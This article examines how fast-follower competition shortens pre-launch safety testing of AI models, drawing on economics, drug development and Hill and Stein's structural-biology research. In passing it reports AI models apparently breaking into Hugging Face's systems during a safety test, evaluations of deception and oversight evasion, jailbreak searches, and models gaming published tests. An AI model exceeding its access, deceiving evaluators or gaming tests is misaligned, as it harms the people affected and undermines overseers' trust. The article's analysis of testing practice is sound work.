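# Fast-follower competition and safety testing before AI model launches

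## Fast followers, appropriability and testing before launch

A fast follower is a firm that launches a competing version of a new product soon after the first one appears. The leader is the firm whose product is first, or most capable, at a given moment. In a fast-moving market, a firm can lead one month and follow the next. Fast following matters for safety because testing takes time, and a rival may win customers while a firm is still looking for faults in its product. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face this trade-off with each new model, as makers of medicines and telephones do with each new product.

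### Two ways of becoming a fast follower

Strategy advisers often recommend that established companies let others enter a new market first. Lieberman (2026) explains why in the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*. The pioneer pays to educate buyers and to find out which technical approach works and what customers want, and the follower gets much of the benefit free. A follower that times its entry well also avoids the pioneer's mistakes. Large firms often already have the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and a known brand, that a firm needs besides the invention to earn money from it. Lieberman's stock example of a fast follower is Microsoft.

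Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a standard work on who profits from inventions, notes that followers "may or may not be imitators". Some firms start building their product after they see the first one on sale, while others were already developing theirs and launched later. New medicines mostly fit the second pattern. According to *Timelines of translational science*, an analysis of drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014, most of the recent follow-on drugs were in clinical trials at the same time as the first drug of their type. The order of entry can also be unclear because, as Lieberman points out, firms often enter a market at about the same time and observers disagree about when the market began.

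An imitator can watch the leader's product fail in public before finishing its own, so it may have good reason to test less. But a firm that narrowly lost the race to launch did most of its work before the leader's product went on sale. If that firm tests much less than the leader did, what it learned from the leader's product can explain only a little of the difference.

### Appropriability

Appropriability is the degree to which an innovator, rather than its imitators, keeps the profit from an innovation. Teece gives the example of Royal Crown, a small drinks company that was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once, and Royal Crown got no lasting advantage from either idea. Its lead time, the period between an innovator's launch and the arrival of a close substitute, was short. Anyone could see the can on the shelf,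 but rivals cannot work out the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup from the product, and Teece lists it among the technologies that are easy to protect.

Teece also argues that a firm with strong patents, or with a technology that is hard to copy, has time to run trials and fix a poor first design before imitators overtake it. Teece has in mind designs that customers will buy, and the argument extends only partly to safety, because a protected firm need not use the extra time to look for dangers. Weak protection shortens the leader's head start, which is a reason to hurry, but it may also reduce what the firm earns by being first, and so what it loses by waiting a week.

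### What testing before an AI launch consists of

Developers begin with dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do serious harm if it tried or was asked to. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive and evade oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Some testers used versions with fewer safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. OpenAI also gave biology experts a version that answers any request, and they tested it on their own scenarios and judged how much it would help a motivated novice.

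Other tests, known as red teaming, attack the safeguards themselves. Much of this work is a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes attacks by human experts and external testers, as well as an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. The automated search used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

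Outside testers take part in both kinds of work, usually on a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. The material they receive varies widely. For Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) ran its own evaluations throughout training and gave outsiders an early snapshot so they could test when the model refuses requests. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), OpenAI's own staff ran the main experiment. They retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which takes computing equipment that few others have. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and their comments led OpenAI to change the procedure.

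OpenAI's routine for a reported jailbreak is to reproduce it, mitigate it and test again. The retest is easy to skip when a launch date is near. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not properly check the final configuration, so the public had no confirmation of the fix from the institute.

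Finally, the developer publishes a system card, which some developers call a model card, reporting the model's safety tests and their results. The card often summarizes outside testers' findings. The testers may publish more themselves, though under OpenAI's contracts the company reviews and approves such publications first.

Automated searches mostly need computing power, so a rich developer can do a great deal of automated testing without moving its launch date. A search that needs 700,000 processor-hours would take about 80 years on a single processor, but about three days if spread evenly over 10,000. The rest of the work is harder to speed up, because somebody has to invent a test for an ability that no earlier model had, find the bugs in the test, run it, and work out whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a weak test, and any retest has to wait for the fix.

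According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside testers given one to three weeks can apply existing tools but will often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new methods, build the supporting software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed. Under the European Union's code of practice for developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer access also has drawbacks. It occupies the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much over four weeks that the version tested differs from the one the public gets.

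The testing window, the time testers have with a product before its launch, is easy to misread. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is miclchen's list of publicly stated access times, compiled with AI help and spot checks. miclchen warns there that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of testing. An outside tester's window also excludes the developer's own tests, which may have run for months. The launch can also happen in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Some testers have told reporters that their windows have shrunk from weeks to days, which is a serious complaint but concerns one part of the testing.

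### Two questions about cutting corners

Fast followers may cut corners on safety testing, and the threat of fast followers may make leaders cut corners, but either can happen without the other. A follower can learn from the leader but may already be losing customers. A leader has nobody ahead to learn from and fears losing part of its product's value because a rival launches first, which economists call preemption. Followers might test carefully in an industry where leaders rush, and a rule aimed only at followers would not address the leaders' behavior.

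Both questions depend on what counts as cutting a corner. A firm cuts corners when it launches with more residual risk (the chance of a serious failure that remains when testing stops) than it would have accepted without the rival. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of this.

A shorter testing period does not always mean that a firm cut corners. Suppose a leader tests for 60 days and launches with a 2% chance of a serious failure. One follower studies what went wrong with the leader's product, looks for those faults first, and reaches 2% in 30 days. A second follower would also have tested until it reached 2% if it had no rivals, but it is losing customers and launches after 20 days at 4%. Only the second follower cut corners, although both tested for at most half as long as the leader. A firm can also cut corners while testing a new model for longer than any of its earlier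 ones, if the model is more dangerous and the firm would have tested it even longer without rivals.

Fast followers in medicine can learn from the leader's tests. *Drug-development, dose-selection, rational combinations from bench-to-bedside*, a review of how drugs get from laboratory to patient, contrasts a drug that works in a new way with a later one of the same type. The first drug needs extended testing because nobody knows whether its mechanism will work in people as it did in animals. The later drug's developer has a roadmap to follow and a benchmark to beat. The review also warns that the science around an established drug may be widely accepted without being well understood, or even mostly correct. A follower in any field that relies on the leader's tests will therefore miss the problems those tests missed.

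AI developers also reuse their own earlier tests. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports checking the model against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, so that part of the work did not have to start from scratch. It is less clear how much of this knowledge reaches other companies. That depends on spillover, meaning knowledge that rivals get without paying for it. If a leader keeps its failures private, its followers have to rediscover them.

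A definition of corner-cutting based on residual risk is hard to apply. Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without its rival, so researchers have to infer it, for example from what the same firm did when competition was weaker or from internal documents that become public. Residual risk itself is also hard to measure in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on published tests may only mean that the model learned to game them in training. Much of the evidence is therefore still about how many days or weeks firms spend on testing. A sudden fall in testing time is a reason to ask what the firm knew and what it left undone. The definition also leaves out dangerous firms that would have been just as careless without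 competition.

### Why look at other industries

Developers have been running elaborate safety tests on AI models for only a few years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before launch since GPT-4, released in March 2023. Other industries have records that researchers can use to study what happened after hurried launches. Drug and device companies have followed one another into markets for decades, under regulators that count injuries and deaths. Smartphone makers have a record of defects and recalls, and the history of search engines shows how entering early or late affected a company's fortunes. The comparison with AI is weaker in some cases than in others, depending largely on who sets the test, who bears the harm and how soon failures appear.

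The more control a firm has over its own testing, the more easily it can shorten that testing when a rival launches. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence for it, however close the competition, while phone makers largely decide for themselves when a handset is ready. AI has so far been closer to phones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the former evaluator Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". European law now puts duties on developers, with enforcement powers from August 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may decline to follow the code and show in some other way that it complies.

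A faulty phone mostly harms the people who bought it, and its maker bears much of the cost through refunds and lawsuits. A failing AI model can hurt people who never chose to use it. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. Insurance might make developers pay for such risks in advance, but Fortune (2026) notes that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, since most of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models. A firm that expects others to bear the losses has less reason to delay a launch and lose sales.

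An overheating phone battery may be discovered within weeks, while the phone is still on sale and the fault can still hurt the maker's reputation. Some drug side effects take years to appear. AI failures include both kinds. Users may find a jailbreak on the first day, but *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that arise in long tasks, in models with memory or among many copies working together. If a newer model replaces the old one before such a fault appears, the developer has already collected most of the reward for launching early. AI failures can also come earlier than those of phones or drugs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong aims would do its damage during training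 or internal tests, so delaying the launch would not prevent it.

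## How the cost of delay sets testing time

A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how a rival's appearance changes the choice between more testing and an earlier launch.

### When to stop testing

Suppose a product would be worth V to the firm if it launched today. That value shrinks at a rate d per week of delay, because buyers go elsewhere and the product ages, so a launch after m weeks is worth V·exp(-d·m), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of a serious failure starts at p. Testing, together with fixing what the tests find, shrinks that chance at a rate k per week, to p·exp(-k·m). A failure costs the firm L in refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation. The firm picks the number of weeks that gives the largest value of

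V·exp(-d·m) - L·p·exp(-k·m)

Each week of testing removes less risk than the week before. The firm should stop when one more week would lower the expected cost of a failure by no more than it lowers the value of the launch. At that point k·L·p·exp(-k·m) = d·V·exp(-d·m), and solving for m gives

m = ln(k·L·p / (d·V)) / (k - d)

The formula holds when k is greater than d, meaning that testing removes risk faster than delay removes value. If the formula gives a negative testing time, the firm does best to launch without testing.

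Let V and L both be 1,000, and let p and k both be 0.3, so that a week of testing removes about a quarter of the remaining risk. With no rival close behind, d might be 0.02, and the product would take about 35 weeks to lose half its value. The firm then tests for about 5.4 weeks and launches with a 6% chance of a serious failure. Now suppose a rival is about to launch and only d changes, rising to 0.07, so that the product would lose half its value in ten weeks. The best testing time drops to about 1.1 weeks, and the risk at launch rises to about 22%. Testing for the original 5.4 weeks would give the firm an expected value of about 627 instead of 710. At a d of 0.09 or more, the firm would not test at all.

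### Inherited knowledge and costly delay

Suppose a follower that has learned from the leader's failures starts with half the leader's risk (p = 0.15) and is in no particular hurry (d = 0.02). It tests for about 2.9 weeks, roughly half as long as the leader, and launches with a risk of about 6%. It tests for less time because it started with less risk, not because it was less careful.

The result follows from the stopping rule. When the firm stops testing, the remaining risk equals (d·V)/(k·L) multiplied by exp(-d·m), which is close to 1 if the delay is short. The starting risk p affects the remaining risk only slightly, through m. Knowledge inherited from the leader therefore changes how quickly a firm reaches the risk it is willing to accept, but hardly changes that risk. A higher cost of delay makes the firm willing to accept more risk.

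| Firm | Starting risk | Value lost per week (about) | Weeks of testing | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with no close rival | 30% | 2% | 5.4 | 6% |
| Leader with a close rival | 30% | 7% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Follower that has learned and is in no hurry | 15% | 2% | 2.9 | 6% |
| Follower that has learned but is losing customers | 15% | 7% | 0 | 15% |

The follower in the bottom row did stop testing early, since without the pressure it would have continued until the risk fell to 6%. Its product is still safer than the hurried leader's. A regulator would therefore blame the leader if it compared only the products, but the follower if it compared only the testing times.

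A follower may also inherit better tests. If k doubles to 0.6 and the starting risk stays at 30%, an unhurried firm tests for 3.8 weeks instead of 5.4 and launches with a risk of about 3%. A hurried firm with the same tests spends longer testing, 1.8 weeks instead of 1.1, because each week now removes enough risk to justify the delay. Its risk at launch is about 10% instead of 22%. Spending on faster testing can therefore offset much of the risk that a race adds.

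This assumes that the follower knows how much it has learned. Suppose it believes that its starting risk is 15%, but the leader's tests missed so much that the true figure is 30%. It will test for 2.9 weeks and launch with a risk of nearly 13%, thinking that the risk is 6%. The extra risk comes from a mistake rather than corner-cutting, but customers are exposed to it either way.

### Harm that the firm does not pay for

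L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose a failure also does 4,000 of damage to people outside the firm. If a firm without a close rival had to pay the full 5,000, it would test for about 11 weeks and launch at a risk of about 1%, instead of the 6% at which it launches when it pays only for its own losses. This gap exists even for a monopolist.

A rival makes the gap much wider. For the firm that pays only its own losses, a rise in d from 0.02 to 0.07 lowers expected value by about 128. Expected damage to outsiders rises by about 625, because the chance of a failure rises from 6% to 22%. If the firm with a rival had to pay for all the harm, it would test for about eight weeks and launch with a chance of failure under 3%. It would test for longer than a firm that has no rival and pays for a fifth of the harm. In this example, then, making the firm pay for all the harm improves safety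 more than removing its rival.

Much of the value that a firm loses by delaying a launch is not lost to society, because customers buy from a competitor instead. Delay harms the public mainly when the product is useful and nothing similar is on sale.

The model treats d as given, although a rival's decision about testing helps determine it. Models with several strategic players account for this. The model also assumes that risk declines smoothly, but some faults appear only in long tests, and a firm that drops those tests will leave in place all the faults they would have found. Researchers can try to measure d for AI models, but this model cannot show whether people under competitive pressure behave as it predicts.

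### A test of rushing in biology

Direct tests of rushing are rare because outsiders can rarely measure both how long a project took and how well the work was done. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where both can be measured. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by crystallizing a protein, exposing the crystals to X-rays and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes dates and quality scores. The team that publishes first gets more of the credit.

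In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein and neither can see what the other is doing. Each decides how much to invest in getting started, which in this field means growing a usable crystal. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work, m, so as to maximize

exp(-r·m)·P·Q(m)·[π·a + (1 - π)·b]

Here r is the discount rate, P is the potential of the project, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but at a slowing rate. The chance of finishing first, π, falls as scientists work longer. The shares of the project's value that go to first and second place are a and b. Scientists publish sooner when a is much larger than b, and when they are likely to have a rival who started at about the same time.

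P multiplies the whole expression, so a project's importance alone is no reason to hurry. Scientists hurry on important projects because these attract more investment and therefore more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important questions.

Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only what was known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. This measure is rough, because the predictions capture about 18% of the variation in citation rank. Their quality index combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many angles in the protein's backbone are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all these scores itself, so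 scientists can't exaggerate them. The measure of time is weaker because it runs from the X-ray session to the day the team deposits the structure, and so leaves out growing the crystals, which can take longest.

Their sample held 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind to come out. Among ordinary university and company teams, they compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. Only about one in ten high-potential structures had been in a race that two teams were both close to finishing, but that rate was over 60% higher than for low-potential structures. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

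Difficulty seems to explain little of the lower quality of work on promising proteins. Larger proteins are usually harder to work on, but adjusting for size shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth. The same lead scientist also does worse work on more promising proteins, so the gap isn't just due to careless scientists choosing them. However, within one scientist's projects, the difference in speed is no longer statistically significant.

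### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a stronger check. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four-fifths for other teams, so they have less to lose if somebody else finishes first. The quality of their structures falls much less steeply on promising proteins than other teams' does, whereas difficulty alone would make both fall equally steeply. They also spend slightly longer on promising proteins than on others.

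Hill and Stein subtract the pattern in the structural-genomics groups from that in the ordinary teams and attribute the difference to competition. By this estimate, competition makes teams finish high-potential structures more than four months sooner and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this cautious, since the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. The quality loss from racing is therefore probably between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations.

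The structural-genomics groups also show that elapsed time can be a misleading measure of quality. On average, they finish more than a year sooner than other teams, partly because they often do not write a paper. Yet their structures are about as good as other teams' structures for unpromising proteins and better for promising ones.

The archive data cannot rule out every other explanation, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They randomly told some that another team was very probably working on the same thing and others that probably nobody was. Scientists told of a likely rival said they would need 11 months to submit a paper, compared with 17 months for the others. The effect on care was much smaller. An index of six precautions, including repeating key experiments and reviewing code, fell by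 3.4%, with somewhat larger falls for repeating or adding experiments. Results were similar in most fields when Hill and Stein extended the survey to other sciences, although the 8,237 researchers who replied were fewer than one in ten of those contacted.

If the answers are honest, scientists under pressure save much of their time without skipping checks, perhaps by working longer hours or dropping other projects. But people may not like to admit that they would skip checks.

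### What the rushed work cost

The lost quality matters to people who use the structures. Designing a drug to fit a protein requires a structure resolved to about 2.5 angstroms or finer (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter), and about 35% of the ordinary teams' structures are too coarse.

Later teams deposit better versions, and the best of these eventually closes about three-quarters of the gap between the original structure and what a structural-genomics group would have produced. But the repair usually means growing new crystals and starting again, which costs about $120,000 a structure. It would have been cheaper for the original team to slow down. The first improved version also takes 3.1 years to appear on average.

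Hill and Stein put the total cost of this repeated work since the archive opened in 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, which they offer only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The low figure covers about 19,000 repeats that fully made up the lost quality, at $80,000 each. The high figure covers all of the repeated structures, about 55,000, at $160,000 each. Some teams would surely have repeated structures without any racing, for instance because their equipment had improved, so the high figure in particular looks too large.

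### What second place costs

How much a team should hurry depends on how much it would lose by finishing second. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examined 1,611 races between teams working on the same protein. In each race, the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so it had finished without the winner's help. The losing papers drew 21% fewer citations over five years. The loser thus received 44% of the pair's combined citations, a much more even split than the winner-take-all contest that many theories assume.

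The penalty depends heavily on how far the loser lags behind the winner. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no fewer citations, while those that came out about eight months later had about half as many. The delay may not explain that whole gap, since some of the slower teams may have chosen to wait or had weaker projects. Most of the citation penalty comes from which journal publishes the paper. Top journals rarely accept a paper if someone else published the result before it was submitted, and when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the citation gap was only about 4%.

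Scientists overestimate both the chance of losing to a competitor and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists, who guessed on average that a team has a 27% chance of losing to a competitor between submitting a paper and publishing it. In the archive data, the chance was 3%. The scientists also guessed that losing would reduce a paper's citations by 59%, but the measured reduction was 21%. Multiplying the chance by the penalty gives an expected loss at this stage of about 16% of citations based on the scientists' guesses, and less than 1% based on the data.

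Their fear is partly justified. A rival can also publish long before the paper is ready to submit, and losing a race affects later work too. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. The survey questions did not cover this effect. Even so, the scientists' guesses about the risk to the paper itself were far too high, and people decide how fast to work based on the danger they perceive.

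An exaggerated fear of rivals shortens a firm's testing as much as a real rise in d would. In the illustration, one leader's product loses 2% of its value a week. If its managers believe the figure is 7%, they will test for 1.1 weeks and launch at 22% risk, which lowers the firm's expected value from 838 to about 762. Better information about rivals would then make the product safer and the firm richer. However, Hill and Stein surveyed scientists, and managers with sales figures may judge the danger better.

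Some teams were still working when they learned they had lost, so they could use the winner's results. They were about eight percentage points more likely to use molecular replacement, a technique that takes a known, similar structure as the starting point for a new one. This made the job easier, but they took about 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited their structures when they lost. They also covered more proteins and wrote more about what the proteins do. Part of the difference arises because the archive releases every deposited structure after a year. Teams that gave up before depositing are also missing from the data. Still, knowledge from a rival need not shorten a project. With first place gone, these teams seem to have used it to produce fuller papers.

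### From laboratories to firms

Every structure in the study of quality was the first of its kind to appear, so the evidence is about leaders, or at least winners who feared that someone else would finish first. It supports the idea that the threat of a rival can make a leader cut corners, but it doesn't show that followers do worse work than leaders.

According to Hill and Stein, another field would show the same pattern only if people agree beforehand on which projects are promising, coming second hurts, and quality comes more from steady effort than from lucky breakthroughs. Firms that want the same customers often agree on what is worth building. But coming second hurts some of them much less than others, because a large firm with its own distribution can arrive late and still sell. Safety testing depends partly on luck, since a tester may find the worst fault on the first day or never.

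Rushing is an old worry in business too. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, links Hill and Stein's work to a concern that inventors may file early and refine their inventions less, because patents go to whoever files first. A filing date, like a publication date, clearly settles who came first. Most product launches are less clear-cut, because a firm can launch in stages and improve the product afterwards.

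In some respects firms have more reason to hurry than scientists do. In Hill and Stein's model, a project's potential affects how fast scientists work only by attracting rivals, whereas a firm with a more valuable product loses more money for each week of delay even if it has no rivals. In the illustration, doubling V while L stays the same cuts an unhurried firm's testing from 5.4 weeks to 2.9. Firms can also see and react to one another's launches, while structural biologists work in secret and usually learn of a rival only when the rival publishes.

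However, a scientist who publishes a low-quality protein structure faces few consequences, while a firm whose product injures people may have to pay a great deal in compensation. This should make firms more careful, as long as victims can hold them liable and the fault is discovered in time. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, so other scientists can see which work was hasty, but buyers of AI models have no comparably good guide to quality.

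The largest difference may be how hard it is to repair rushed work. Hill and Stein contrast protein structures with a survey of birds' egg proteins published in 1960. If the ornithologist had rushed out a survey of half as many species, anyone could have added the rest later without redoing the first half, whereas a blurry protein structure usually has to be redone from the start. Software is often more like the bird survey, because a developer can patch a fault without rebuilding the product. That makes an early launch more defensible. But a patch doesn't help people the fault has already harmed, and the developer can't patch copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

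Hill and Stein describe an informal rule that removed the pressure to rush in the early days of structural biology. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could expect others to leave that protein alone, so it could take its time over the part of the work where care matters most. The rule depended on a small community where people knew each other's work. As the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, the rule became too hard to enforce, and scientists went back to keeping their projects secret.

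## What protects an innovator's lead, and how fast rivals copy

A patent can settle who came first before a firm has finished the slow, careful part of the work, as announcing a crystal once did for structural biologists. Few firms have protection that strong. Most keep their lead in other ways or lose it quickly, and how they keep it affects how much an extra week of testing hurts them.

### Who profits from an invention

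Teece's account, first published in 1986, begins with legal protection. A patent gives its owner the sole right to use an invention for a limited time, but rivals can often get the same result by a method the patent does not cover. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well, but they protect manufacturing processes badly. A firm can keep its technology secret instead, but only if buyers cannot work it out from the product.

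Where the law gives little protection, how fast a rival can copy an innovation depends on how easily it can get the knowledge behind it. Codified knowledge, such as a formula or a circuit diagram, passes easily between firms, and spies can steal it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, and rivals usually have to learn it from someone who can demonstrate it.

If rivals can copy an invention easily, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets. Some of these are easy to find. The inventor of a new running shoe can choose among many ordinary shoe factories that want the work. But a complicated medical machine needs trained service staff, and if only a few firms have them, those firms can demand a large share of the profit or sell a copy themselves.

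The British music and electronics company EMI launched the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, and EMI could not provide the training and servicing that hospitals needed. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and General Electric was taking orders for its own scanner by 1976. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and was out of the business within eight years of the launch.

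A head start is also worth little if the design is wrong. De Havilland launched its Comet jet airliner several years before Boeing launched the 707, but Teece says the Comet had technical and commercial flaws. De Havilland had already gone into production, and its sunk costs and damaged reputation kept it from switching to a design like Boeing's. Douglas took second place behind Boeing.

Teece recommends that innovators keep the basic design open until they know what buyers want, and try several prototypes where that is cheap. But they have less time for this when their product is easy to imitate. They also have to build or buy distribution and service before imitators do, so some of the pressure to launch early comes from the need to secure these assets rather than from the product itself.

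### What copying costs

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation, a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take.

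On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long to get from the start of research to the first sale. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that rivals lacked.

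These ratios cover everything from research to building a factory and starting to market the product, so they do not show how much of the saved time came from testing. An imitator could save 30% of the total time by skipping failed designs and still test for as long as the innovator did.

Patents raised the cost of imitation by about 30% in prescription drugs, but only about 7% in electronics and machinery. Without a patent, an imitator could often have worked out a new drug's composition cheaply and quickly. Rivals still imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

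The Yale survey, which was larger, had similar results. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business. They found that a patent raised the cost of duplicating a new drug, as a percentage of what the innovator spent, by 40 percentage points, compared with 7 to 15 points for major electronics products.

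The managers also estimated how long duplication takes. In 89 of the 129 industries with usable answers, the typical estimate for a major unpatented new product was one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented product, the most common estimate was six months to a year. Usually only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. A leader may therefore know which firms are likely to follow it and roughly how far behind they are.

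### How firms protect a lead

The Yale survey also asked managers to rate ways of protecting new products on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Sales and service efforts averaged 5.6 and lead time 5.4, well ahead of patents at 4.3 and secrecy at 3.6. Among industries with at least ten replies, drugs was the only one where most managers rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues think this is because a drug is a specific molecule, and a court can check whether two molecules are identical more easily than it can decide whether two complex machines work in substantially the same way.

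A later survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994, drew replies from 1,478 industrial laboratories (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*). The laboratories reported the share of their recent product innovations that each method had effectively protected, instead of rating each method.

| Industry | Yale rating of product patents (1 to 7) | Carnegie Mellon: patents effective | Secrecy effective | Lead time effective |
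|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6.5 | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Medical equipment | 4.7 | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| Computers | 3.4 | 41% | 44% | 61% |
| Communications equipment | 3.6 | 26% | 47% | 66% |
| All industries surveyed | 4.3 | 35% | 51% | 53% |

The later survey counted innovations without regard to their value, so its surprisingly even drug figures may be misleading. As Cohen and colleagues point out, patents that protect only one in ten of a firm's innovations may protect 90% of its profits. Both surveys also relied on the opinions of managers, who may disagree about what "effective" means.

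Makers of computers and communications equipment relied most on being early, so delaying a launch used up their main protection, whereas a drug company that delayed a launch still had its patent. Neither survey covered testing, so the findings do not show that these manufacturers tested too little.

Secrecy became much more important for protecting new products between 1983 and 1994. Cohen and colleagues could compare survey results from both years for 33 industries. Secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in the 1983 Yale survey and in 24 of them among large firms in 1994. The wording of the questions had changed, but other evidence from the period supports the same conclusion.

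More secrecy probably makes it harder for followers to test efficiently. A patent publishes a description of the invention, but a firm that hides how its product works has reason to hide its test failures too, because they would show rivals which approaches to avoid. Managers in the Yale survey said the best way to learn about a rival's product was to do their own research, and the second best was to take the product apart. Taking a product apart doesn't necessarily reveal which faults the leader fixed before launch.

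### How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

Innovators' leads shortened sharply during the twentieth century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between a new product's commercial launch and the entry of later competitors for 46 major innovations. It averaged almost 33 years around 1900 but only 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. The interval alone does not show whether the later firms copied the leader or were already working on the same idea.

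How much it hurts a firm to lose its lead depends on whether being first has lasting value. Early research on pioneers, the first firms to enter a market, suggested that it does. Among brands that survive, pioneers have larger market shares on average than later entrants. According to *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 categories of frequently bought consumer goods, a longer lead time gives the pioneer a larger advantage. The second firm to enter takes more than two decades to catch up.

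Some of this advantage comes from how researchers chose and labeled the firms. Studies of surviving brands leave out the pioneers that failed. In one widely used business database, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category. Firms reported only whether they had been "one of the pioneers", so results based on their answers measure the benefit of being early rather than first. These self-described pioneers were more profitable than followers for only 12 to 14 years on average, and less profitable after that.

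Golder and Tellis (1993) counted failed pioneers as well as survivors, and estimated that only 53% of pioneers survived. This helps correct the earlier claims, but a 47% failure rate does not by itself show that going first is a mistake. Many followers fail too, and a fair comparison would follow both groups for the same number of years.

Pioneers do worse where technology improves quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines vintage effects, the benefit that later entrants get from building with newer technology, in 36 product categories. Pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where these effects were large. They also did worse where buyers cared more about quality than variety. A firm in such a market gives up less than it may think by launching a few weeks later with a better product.

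### When protection speeds up a launch and when it slows one down

Strong protection makes being first more valuable, which gives firms a reason to race. Levin and colleagues warn that a larger reward may only cause firms to duplicate one another's work. But once a firm has secured its lead, rivals cannot easily take it away, so the firm can spend more time testing. The effect on safety depends on whether firms secure their lead before they test or by launching.

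Drug companies usually secure it before they test a drug in people. Magazzini, Pammolli and Riccaboni (2013), in *R&D, Within and Between Patent Competition in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, model a race to patent a drug, followed by the trials it must pass before it can go on sale. Suppose the patent lasts T years from the start of the trials, and the trials take t years at a cost of c a year. If the drug then earns v a year until the patent expires, starting the trials is worthwhile when

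v·(T - t) > c·t

An extra year of trials adds a year of expenses and takes away a year of protected sales. If T is 20 and t is 8, for example, the firm loses one of its 12 protected years. That is about 8% of its protected sales, or roughly 0.16% for each week of delay, compared with 2% a week for the unhurried leader in the earlier illustration. But a drug with sales of $1 billion a year still loses about $19 million of protected sales for each week of delay, so a strong patent does not remove the temptation to shorten the trials.

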